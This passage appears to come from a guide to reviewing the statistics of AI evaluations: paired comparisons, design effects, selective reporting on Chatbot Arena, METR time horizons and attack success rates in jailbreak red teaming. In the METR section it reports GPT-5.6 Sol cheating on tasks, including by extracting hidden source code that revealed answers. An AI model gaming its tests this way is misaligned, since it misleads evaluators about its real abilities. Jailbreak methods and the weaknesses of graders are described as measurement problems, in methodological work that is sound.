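| Items only the new model got right | Items only the old model got right | Gap (items) | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.04 |
| 14 | 6 | 8 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 32 | 8 | about 0.4 |

A reviewer should therefore ask for item-by-item results. Looking at whether the two models' separate intervals overlap is no substitute, because the intervals overlap in every row of the table, including the two where the difference is significant. If the authors won't release the items, Miller recommends that they publish the gap, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' item scores. In the example the correlation is 0.67, and the standard error follows from it:

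√(2.85² + 2.62² − 2 × 0.67 × 2.85 × 2.62) = 2.2 points

Miller's invented example compares two models on three benchmarks. One model wins on two of them, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and loses on the third by 2.5. In the paired analysis, only the loss is distinguishable from noise, because that benchmark has 5,000 items. A reader who chose the model with more wins would be relying on two gaps that could be noise.

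### Related items

The formulas so far assume that each item is a separate draw from the pool. Many benchmarks instead include several questions about one passage, or one question translated into several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage may fail every question about it, so three such questions provide less information than three unrelated ones.

The design effect measures the loss. With m items in each group and a correlation of ρ between results in the same group, it is

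design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the 198 questions came in 66 groups of three with ρ = 0.5, the design effect would be 2. The 198 questions would then give only as much precision as 99 independent ones, and the margin on the old model's score would grow by a factor of √2, from ±5.6 to ±7.9 points. For the paired gap, ρ is the correlation between the *differences* within a group, which may be lower. If it were also 0.5, the margin would grow from ±4.4 to ±6.2 points.

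Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for real results from Anthropic's models. The last column shows the number of questions divided by the design effect, which is the square of the ratio of the two standard errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Simple standard error | Standard error allowing for groups | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,040 |
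| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,850 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise score.

Even a small correlation within groups can greatly reduce the effective sample size when the groups are large. Suppose a coding benchmark takes 50 problems from each of 10 software projects, and ρ is only 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 500 problems give about as much precision as 145 independent ones. Adding more problems from the same projects would improve precision very little. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) makes the number of sources part of planning an evaluation for precision. With as few as 10 groups, even the corrected standard error is unreliable and often too small.

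Repeated attempts at one question also form a group. If the developer runs each of the 198 questions ten times, it has 198 average scores, not 1,980 independent results. Entering 1,980 into the formula gives a margin of error that is much too narrow.

### How many items a comparison needs

Power is the chance that a test will detect a gap of a given size if the gap exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power at a significance level of 5%, and for those values the number of items needed is about

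n = 7.85 × v / δ²

Here δ is the gap as a fraction and v is the variance of the item-by-item differences, which was 0.099 in the example. The 7.85 comes from (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 corresponds to the statistical power.

| True gap (points) | Items needed | Items needed with a design effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 | about 200 | about 400 |
| 4 | about 490 | about 980 |
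| 3 | about 870 | about 1,740 |
| 2 | about 1,950 | about 3,900 |
| 1 | about 7,800 | about 15,600 |

So the developer's test could reliably detect a gap of 6.3 points or more. If the new model really were 4 points better, a test of this size would reach significance only about 44% of the time. The developer could have worked this out from earlier results before paying for the run.

Under slightly different assumptions, Miller calculates that a benchmark needs 969 items to detect a 3-point gap, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. That is hard to reach for a benchmark like FrontierMath, where a specialist needs hours to check a single problem. Its makers can still publish it with fewer items, but they can't use it to rank models that are 2 points apart.

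#### Running each item more than once

Repeated attempts can partly make up for a shortage of items. The variance of a score comes partly from which items the makers happened to choose and partly from the model's inconsistency on each item. Making K attempts at each item divides the second part by K but doesn't change the first.

Miller calculates how much repeated attempts reduce variance on a benchmark whose items are spread evenly from impossible to certain to be solved. With one attempt per item, the choice of items contributes 1/12 to the variance and the model's inconsistency between attempts contributes 1/6. Two attempts per item cut the total by a third and four cut it by half, but more attempts can never cut it by more than two-thirds. Under similar assumptions, increasing the attempts per item from one to ten in a comparison of two models on 198 items reduces the smallest detectable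 gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Those figures are larger than the 6.3 points in the example because Miller's assumptions imply that the two models disagree on about 44% of the items, compared with 10% in the example. A reviewer should use the actual rate of disagreement when it is known.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to make a model give nearly the same answer each time. Some researchers do this and then present the lack of variation as precision. A model that answers a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time at its normal temperature may always get it right at temperature 0, and may always get a question wrong that it previously answered correctly 40% of the time. In Miller's example, this triples the part of the variance that comes from the choice of questions, which repeated attempts cannot reduce. Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the average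 score, so the test no longer describes the model that people use.

### Small benchmarks

The margins above rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that this method fails on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, usually by making error bars far too small. They recommend other methods, including Bayesian ones, and provide a free software library for them.

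Suppose a model gets 19 of 20 items right. The simple formula gives 95% ± 9.6 points, so the interval extends to an impossible 104.6%. The Wilson interval runs from 76% to 99%. The simple formula's margin is zero if the model gets all 20 right, or if an audit or a red team finds nothing.

For the old model's 158 out of 198, the Wilson interval is 73.7% to 84.8%, almost the same as the simple interval. The warning matters more for the paired comparison, which depends on only 20 of the benchmark's 198 items, and that is a good reason to use the exact test there. The warning also applies to subcategories, since a benchmark of 1,000 items may have only 15 about kidney disease.

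### NIST's guidance

NIST published two documents on evaluation in 2026. The first, AI 800-2, is a draft set of voluntary practices for running automated benchmarks, and NIST invited comments on it until March 31. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offers findings on the reliability of AI agents. Responses like this could change the final version, so a reviewer should not yet cite the draft as a settled standard.

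The second, AI 800-3, separates two statistical quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the items in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider pool of similar items. Future Ethics, a blog that summarises the document, lists the related complaint that published confidence intervals often come from a method that doesn't match the quantity being estimated.

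The difference can be large. The table uses Miller's evenly spread benchmark with 198 items.

| Attempts per item | Margin on benchmark accuracy (points) | Margin on generalised accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.7 | ±7.0 |
| 10 | ±1.8 | ±4.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±4.0 |

A margin of ±1.8 points is correct for the claim that a model gets a particular score on these 198 questions, but the broader claim that the model is good at science needs a margin of ±4.4 points. A reviewer can tell which margin a paper reports by asking whether the calculation treated the questions as fixed or as a sample.

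For generalised accuracy, NIST proposes generalised linear mixed models. A simple version adds to the ability-and-difficulty formula from psychologists' tests the assumption that item difficulties are random draws from a bell curve. Because many AI models answer the same items, the analysis can estimate how hard each item is and use that to estimate every model's accuracy. NIST tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, and reports that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. According to NIST, it also estimates how much of the variation comes from each source, and a reviewer can use the estimated item difficulties to look for faulty items.

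The extra precision comes from extra assumptions. Executive Gov, a trade publication, states that the statistical model must be correctly specified. If the items fall into two clusters, one trivial and one nearly impossible, a single bell curve describes their difficulties badly. A reviewer who can't check the fit should also ask for the simple standard error, and for an explanation if the two lead to different conclusions.

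### Selective reporting

All these calculations assume the authors would have published the result whatever it was. In the example, a gap must reach about 4.4 points to be significant. If the new model were really 2 points better and the developer published only significant results, every published gap would be more than twice the true one.

A developer can also choose which model's score to report. Suppose it trains ten equally good versions, any two of which disagree on about 20 of the 198 questions, and reports only the best score. That score will be about 2.5 points above the versions' true average, or about 3.2 points above it with 27 versions. Most of the new model's 4-point lead could therefore be due to chance, if the developer reported the best of 27 equally good versions.

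Choosing among benchmarks has a similar effect. If two equally good models are compared on 20 independent benchmarks, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

#### Chatbot Arena

The number 27 is how many versions Meta tested on the voting site Chatbot Arena in the period before it released Llama 4. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined the site using records of about 2 million votes on 243 models. They found that Arena let a few companies, including Meta, test many versions in private and publish only the scores they liked. They also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

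Private testing also gives a company more of Arena's prompts and votes to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts. The gain shows how much a model can adapt to Arena, but it is weak evidence that the model improved elsewhere, because the test and the training data come from the same source.

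Most of the lead authors work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and has its own models on Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show their model to voters less often than commercial models.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputes several of the study's claims and says that all developers may test multiple versions. It also argues that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in after release. This is right for the part of the bias that is due to luck. If a version gained 20 rating points by luck over its first 2,000 votes, another 18,000 votes would reduce the error to about 2 points. But LMArena used to announce a pre-tested model once it had 2,000 votes in total, including those from private testing, so the announced score could include the full error.

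Arena now promises to mark such scores as provisional until the model has 2,000 votes cast after its release, but only if the developer tested more than ten versions at once. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high, and Arena would not mark it as provisional. Singh and colleagues propose banning the withdrawal of any score and capping developers at perhaps three versions at a time, which would reduce the average overestimate to about 0.8 standard errors.

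New votes also can't correct for a version that voters really do prefer, perhaps because of its chatty style. Its high Arena score is accurate, but the unpublished scores would have shown how much the company's models vary and how many versions it had tested. Arena's first response stressed that it publishes only the released model's score. The blogger Simon Willison similarly objects that this misses the point, because the policy encourages companies to submit dozens of models and hide all the scores but the best.

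For any headline score, a reviewer should ask how many versions, prompts, settings and benchmarks the authors tried, and when they chose the ones they report. If they chose after seeing the results, they should run the chosen version once more on new items.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon may be the most quoted number in AI evaluation, and it depends on a statistical model as well as test results. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work by itself. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

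METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. An agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−β(ln h − ln t))

If h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, then the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is only 1.2 hours.

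#### The data behind the curve

In January, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that would take a person at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR's later analysis suggests that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could easily take 5 hours or 50.

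The new tasks changed the results for the same AI models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones, so part of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks.

METR's confidence intervals account for the choice of tasks. To compute them, METR repeatedly draws at random from about 80 families of related tasks, then from the tasks within each family, then from the attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was about 12 hours, roughly twice the previous leader's. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours and concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

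The two models attempted the same tasks, so a paired analysis could give a narrower interval for the ratio between them. METR fits and resamples each model separately, so its analysis doesn't show whether the interval would be narrower.

#### The March correction

In March, METR (2026) explained a mistake in how it had fitted the curves. The software was supposed to find the curve that best matched the results, but it also penalized steep slopes, so all the curves came out a little too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

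The estimated horizon depends heavily on the slope. Suppose two fits both put a model's pass rate on one-hour tasks at 80%. With a slope of 0.8, the model's 50% horizon is 5.7 hours, but with a slope of 0.6 it is 10 hours. Results on long tasks would show which fit is right, but when the benchmark has so few of them, results on short tasks can determine the estimate for long ones.

METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve the model's results, because the fitted curve became steeper without a few failures on easy tasks.

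Other reasonable choices also moved the Opus 4.6 estimate:

- Leaving out the public tasks cut it by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks that the model did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
- Treating every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task cut recent models' estimates by 10–15%.
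- Correcting for errors in the task lengths cut it by perhaps 25–40%, though METR considers this figure very uncertain.

Most of the alternatives gave results within the published interval, which is a reason to read the interval as well as the headline number. Most of the results were also lower than 12 hours, which suggests that figure was somewhat high.

The long-term trend is much more certain. From the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the estimate grew from about 3.5 minutes to 12 hours, a factor of about 200. With a doubling time of 131 days, an error of a factor of two at either end would shift the trend by only about four months. A reviewer can therefore accept a claim about several years of growth and still reject one about which of two new models is ahead. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), agrees that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements.

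#### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it treated the attempts in which Sol cheated.

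| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

None of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable. The second and third values therefore describe tasks far longer than any the model attempted. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

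Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the task as instructed, but a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success measures how often the model gets the grader to accept its work. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all of METR's data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. A reviewer should ask for the result under each of these three rules, and for the number of attempts affected on the long tasks.

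METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It instead based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other models on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

On November 20, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report that relies partly on another outlet, says that METR added much longer tasks and that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Before repeating that figure, a reviewer should check the update's appendix on human baselines for how many of the week-long tasks a person has completed under timed conditions.

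## Reviewing attack success rates in red teaming

In the dose example, five testers pursued 40 harmful goals and achieved 6, so the company reported an attack success rate of 15%. The 95% Wilson interval for 6 out of 40 runs from 7% to 29%, but it only accounts for chance in which goals the testers pursued. A pharmacy also needs to know what the testers could do, how many times they tried each goal and what the grader accepted as a success. A change in any of these could move the rate well outside that interval.

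Much published red teaming tests jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when it makes sense to compare attack success rates. They point out that the name is misleading, because researchers usually report the share of *goals* achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. Suppose the five testers made ten attempts at each of 40 goals, and 12 of the 400 attempts worked, spread over 6 goals. The rate is 3% per attempt and 15% per goal.

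Each figure estimates a broader quantity, the likelihood that a certain kind of attacker will achieve a certain kind of goal. Four choices define that quantity.

| Choice | In the dose example | A change that could move the 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Testers type into a chat window | Testers can also hide instructions in a scanned prescription |
| Set of harmful requests | 40 requests to approve a dangerous dose | Half of the doses turn out to be unusual but safe |
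| Rule for combining attempts | One success in ten attempts is enough | Only the first attempt counts |
| Grader | An LLM judge looks for approval | A pharmacist also asks whether the dose would hurt the patient |

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the underlying quantities to be comparable. Their example of a failure is a medical trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to measure its quantity well, which depends on the requests and the grader.

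*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) objects that this diagnosis doesn't quantify how much evidence is missing, which matters most when testers find few failures or none.

### The threat model

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) states its threat model clearly. The attacker sends a single text prompt and reads the response, without access to the model's weights or hidden instructions. The benchmark excludes long conversations, images and agents with tools. A low attack success rate on it is therefore no evidence that a model would resist an attacker who persists over twenty messages.

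A threat model should also state which models and requests the attacker can practise on. An attack will usually look more successful if it was tuned on the same model and requests used to report the results. The MLCommons team chose its attack settings using separate requests and meant to exclude from the results every model used to build the attacks. It missed one, a small Qwen model, and disclosed that this model may look more vulnerable than it is.

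### Combining repeated attempts

The clearest example Chouldechova and colleagues describe of attack success rates that aren't comparable comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who introduced a method called Generation Exploitation and compared it with an established attack, GCG, on a Llama 2 model. They reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

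For each harmful request, the paper collected 8 responses under each of 49 model settings, or 392 in total. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and the request counted as a success if that response passed the grader. For GCG, the paper collected one response per request.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 1% and K = 392, that is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%.

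| Chance of success per response | At least one success in 50 | At least one success in 392 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 92% | over 99.9% |

A method that almost never works on a given attempt could therefore easily beat 0.31, so we can't tell from 0.89 and 0.31 which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test. GCG had produced 500 successive versions of each prompt, so the researchers could have tried 392 of them and counted a success if any worked.

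#### Whether the settings mattered

Huang and colleagues had also argued that some settings make a model more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each request under every setting. For the larger of the two Llama 2 chat models, the success rate of a single response stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

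Raising the temperature can leave the success rate for a single response unchanged while increasing the share of requests that succeed at least once over repeated attempts. Suppose that at a low temperature, 20 of 100 requests always succeed and 80 never do. The share that succeed at least once is 20% whether the model answers each request once or 49 times. If every request instead succeeds 20% of the time at a higher temperature, the rate for a single response is still 20%, but almost every request will succeed at least once in 49 attempts.

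#### A baseline with equal attempts

A jailbreak should do better than repeating the unmodified request. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 attempts per request, but they gave their baseline, the unmodified request, only one. On a Llama 2 model, the baseline scored 0.31 and the best jailbreak scored 0.88, plus or minus 0.04.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the same unmodified requests 50 times at a high temperature, and the baseline success rate rose to 0.83. Most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 0.6 on that model. The two teams used different graders, so 0.83 and 0.88 aren't strictly comparable, but much of these jailbreaks' apparent power may have come from the extra attempts.

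*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect at an ordinary sampling temperature. The researchers sent 50 harmful requests to a Llama 2 model without any jailbreak. With one response per request, none of their three graders counted a success. With 100 responses per request, an LLM judge found at least one success for half of the requests, and one researcher who read the responses informally estimated the share at about 42%.

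The rule for combining attempts has to fit the threat model, and every row of a table has to use the same rule. Counting an attack as successful if any attempt works makes sense when an attacker can keep trying, since one success is enough. A company that closes an account after one harmful request should care most about the first attempt. A graph of the success rate against the number of attempts would cover both cases.

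Changing the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks, DeepInception and rewriting, on the model Vicuna. DeepInception had a success rate of 32% with one response per request, and rewriting had 64% with up to 25. When they allowed each attack at most five responses per request, DeepInception's rate rose to 66% and rewriting's fell to 16%. They had also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

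#### Best, average or any

Many attacks come in several versions. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested nine versions of the PAIR attack on a small Mistral model. The best version succeeded on 69% of requests and the average version on 39.7%, but for 88% of requests at least one version succeeded. The 88% figure is the most relevant for a defender whose attackers can try every version, while 39.7% better indicates how a randomly chosen version would perform.

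A reader may not be able to tell from a table's label which figure it contains. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one well-known paper used "Top-1" to mean that any version of an attack succeeded, while another used it for the score of the best single version. PAIR's "Top-1" result could be 88% or 69%, depending on the definition.

### Whether the requests are harmful

Even when two attack success rates combine attempts in the same way, they may not measure safety if complying with the requests does no harm. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests intended to violate AI companies' usage policies. The models they tested complied with 31% to 52% of them without any jailbreak, and with 80–94% in some categories, including adult content. Rates this high without a jailbreak suggest that either the models were remarkably unsafe or something was wrong with the requests.

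Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found one for tips on using adult dating apps and another about how subscriptions on adult websites work. Under any reasonable reading, the policies don't forbid answering either.

They then compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Complying would clearly break the policy for one request and clearly not break it for two, while the other seven were borderline. Many of the requests ask whether the model *can* do something, such as generate campaign materials for various groups, and a model that replies "yes, tell me about your campaign" has not produced any.

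Llama 3 refused the only request that was a clear violation. If a model refused that request and answered the other nine, a grader that counted every answer as a success would report a rate of 90%, even though none of the answered requests was a clear violation. Another reader could dispute the borderline verdicts, but the requests are too weak to support the conclusion of Chu and colleagues, who cited a rate above 80% in this category as evidence that jailbreaks defeat OpenAI's ban on political uses.

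Rates for different kinds of harm are also hard to compare, because nobody matches the difficulty of the requests. If a model complies with 60% of requests about adult content and 20% of requests about hate, the adult-content requests may be milder. The comparison would make sense if both sets were samples of what real users ask, because the rates would then measure how often each kind of failure occurs in use.

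#### Screening requests and pairing them

Maple, Yucel and colleagues screened about 12,000 requests by sending them to twelve AI systems. They kept those that at least two systems answered unsafely, preferring those that most systems handled safely. Two people then chose 24 clear requests for each of 11 hazards. This is a sensible way to remove harmless requests, though it depends on the grader that judged the answers. The final rates apply to this selected set of requests, not to ordinary use.

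The team sent each request both unmodified and inside jailbreaks. Across eight systems, the rate of unsafe responses was 11.08% without jailbreaks and 18.65% with them. A reader who saw only the second figure could easily attribute all of it to the jailbreaks, although the rate was already more than half as high without them.

Three of the eight systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. They may be robust, but they may also have failed to understand the disguised requests, or refused because they recognised the disguise. The grader may also have made mistakes. A reviewer can ask the testers to put harmless requests in the same disguises. If a system refuses those too, its low attack success rate is partly due to refusing anything that looks odd.

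### What counts as success

Maple, Yucel and colleagues could not reproduce some of the success rates reported in the papers that introduced the attacks, partly because researchers have no standard definition of success. Some count any response that isn't a refusal, some require a real attempt to answer, and others require the response to achieve the harmful goal.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported attack success rates. Only 5 papers developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 used a definition from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the grading model, and 23 gave none.

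Wan and colleagues separate whether a model did what the request asked from whether its output could cause harm, two questions that graders often mix. In one case, a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but gave a recipe for a sauce. In another, a model asked for fake news wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding somebody's underwear. A grader that looks only for refusals would count both as successful attacks.

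The paper's rule for counting an attack as successful depends on the severity of the harm. For weapons or hacking, steps towards the goal are enough, even if they wouldn't work. For fake news, the text must plausibly cause harm, so obvious jokes don't count. The rule is explicit, though someone could reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

The definition of a successful attack can determine the whole result. Nguyen and colleagues tested a family of attacks that use languages with little training data. Its average success rate was the highest of eight attacks, 96.0%, when success meant the absence of certain refusal phrases, but the lowest, 2.7%, when an LLM judge also assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that in 31 the model had only translated the request back into English.

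### Graders that favour one system

As the scoring example showed, two equally good systems can get different scores if the judge's error rates differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues add that this can happen even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In their example, two systems each have a true attack success rate of 0.50, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. Applying the earlier formula for a judge's errors to these figures gives the following for 100 responses from each system.

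| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks that the judge counts | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Failed attacks that the judge counts as successes | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 80% | 80% |

Reporting that a judge is 80% accurate on every system doesn't rule out errors that change how the systems rank. In results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, two judges ranked the same two models in opposite orders. One attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based grader, but 64% and 36% according to an LLM judge.

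#### Eight graders on the same responses

Wan and colleagues measured such differences directly. They ran GCG on two older models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with 520 requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. They gave all 1,040 responses to each of eight graders. The first author also labelled every response by hand and counted 48 successes. The last two columns compare each grader with those labels.

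| Grader | Llama 2 success rate | Llama 3 success rate | Successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| LLM judge, 1–5 scale, no stated criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
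| LLM judge, yes or no, no stated criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| LLM judge, 0–10 scale, stated criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| LLM judge, yes or no, stated criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

Human labels show little difference in vulnerability between Llama 2 and Llama 3, but the HarmBench classifier makes Llama 2 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3, and OpenAI Moderation shows the reverse. HarmBench's classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's responses, 32 of which were apparently refusals. Many of those refusals mentioned the bomb or weapon in the request.

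The judge with the 1–5 scale gives the same overall success rate as the annotator, 4.6%, but only because it misses 16 successes and wrongly adds 16. A matching total is therefore poor evidence that a grader works. The judge's rate also depends on the cutoff. Wan and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more as successes, but some papers count only a 5, which would have lowered the rate to 1.3%.

The study has several limits. All the labels come from one annotator, who wrote the rule after a trial round, so a second person might have reclassified some of the 48 successes. The experiment used two small models, one set of English requests and a reduced version of GCG that rarely worked, so a few responses could change which model looked weaker. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, OpenAI Moderation's gap was still statistically significant, but HarmBench's was not. Llama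 Guard ran without its usual list of hazards, and the judges' prompts differed in more than their criteria.

Large differences held up much better. When the team compared GCG with refusal-direction ablation, a far stronger attack, ablation scored 58 to 91 points higher under all eight graders. A reviewer can therefore worry less about the grader when one attack succeeds 90% of the time and the other 5%, provided both had the same number of attempts.

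#### Choosing a grader

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six popular graders with human labels on two sets of responses. JADES, which breaks each harmful request into smaller questions, agreed with the human labels most often on both sets, 92.3% of the time on the first and 95.2% on the second. The team behind JADES built the first set, but another team built the second. Mu ran five of the graders on a shared language model instead of their usual ones, so the released versions may rank differently.

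JailbreakBench's grader was 85.5% accurate on the second set, where people had labelled only 73 of the 330 responses as successes. Mu's other figures imply that the grader labelled about 85 responses as successes and was wrong about roughly 30 of them.

The grader should also be independent of the attack. Nguyen and colleagues used one Qwen model both to write the prompts for an attack called PAP and to grade the responses. With that grader, PAP had the highest average success rate of the eight attacks, 52.7%, but with a separate classifier its rate was 6.7%. The two graders define success differently, so the gap doesn't prove that the Qwen grader was biased towards its own prompts, but only an independent grader could rule that out. Nguyen and colleagues disclose the overlap. They ran the full experiment only once, on three small models, and don't claim statistical significance.

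### Red teaming as a search for examples

Many red teams would reply that they aren't trying to measure anything. They look for failures, especially ones nobody had thought of, so that developers can fix them. Chouldechova and colleagues call such work a type of "existence proof" and exempt it from their argument about comparing rates. If a tester gets the dose model to approve a lethal dose for a child, the claim that the model never does so is false, however many attempts it took.

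A reviewer should judge red-teaming work by the quality of its examples. If an attack gets a model to recommend a drug dose, a pharmacist has to confirm that the dose is dangerous, because a model can agree to a harmful request and then produce nonsense. The report should include the full transcript, the model version and the number of attempts, so that the developer can reproduce the failure. Someone in the threat model also has to be able to carry out the attack. A failure that requires access to the company's servers matters little if the concern is what patients could do.

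The variety of the failures matters more than their number. Three unrelated failures may reveal more weaknesses than thirty that all depend on the same trick. A reviewer can ask who the testers were, which kinds of harm they looked for and what they left out. If the developer claims to have fixed a failure, someone should have tried variations of the original attack, since a fix may block only the exact wording that was reported.

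Such a search can't show how common failures are or which of two systems is safer. Suppose a team reports 30 failures in an old version and 10 in a new one. If the testers spent three weeks on the old version and one week on the new, they found ten failures a week in both. Once a team uses its counts to claim an improvement, it is making a measurement, so both of Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions apply.

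### Questions to ask of a table of attack success rates

1. Who is the attacker, what can they see and do, and are those the attackers that the reader is worried about?
2. Did the researchers tune the attack on the same models or requests that appear in the table?
3. Does each rate count goals, attempts or responses, and how many attempts did each row allow?
4. How often did the unmodified requests succeed, with the same settings and number of attempts?
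5. How many versions of each attack did the researchers try, and does the table give the best, the average or success by any version?
6. Would complying with each request do harm or break a stated policy? (The reviewer should read a random 20.)
7. What definition of success did the grader apply, and what score counted as a success?
8. How often does the grader miss successes and raise false alarms, for each system and each attack?
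9. Did every row use the same grader, and did that model also help to create the attacks?
10. Does the order of the rows stay the same with a second grader?
11. How many goals lie behind each rate, and is the gap larger than its margin of error when the researchers compare the systems goal by goal?

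## Reviewing red teaming that found little or nothing

Suppose the five testers in the dose example had achieved none of their 40 harmful goals. That result wouldn't show that the model never approves a dangerous dose, because a model that rarely fails will often get through 40 attempts without failing. But if the report includes enough detail about how the testers worked, a reviewer can calculate how high the failure rate could still be.

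### The bound from zero failures

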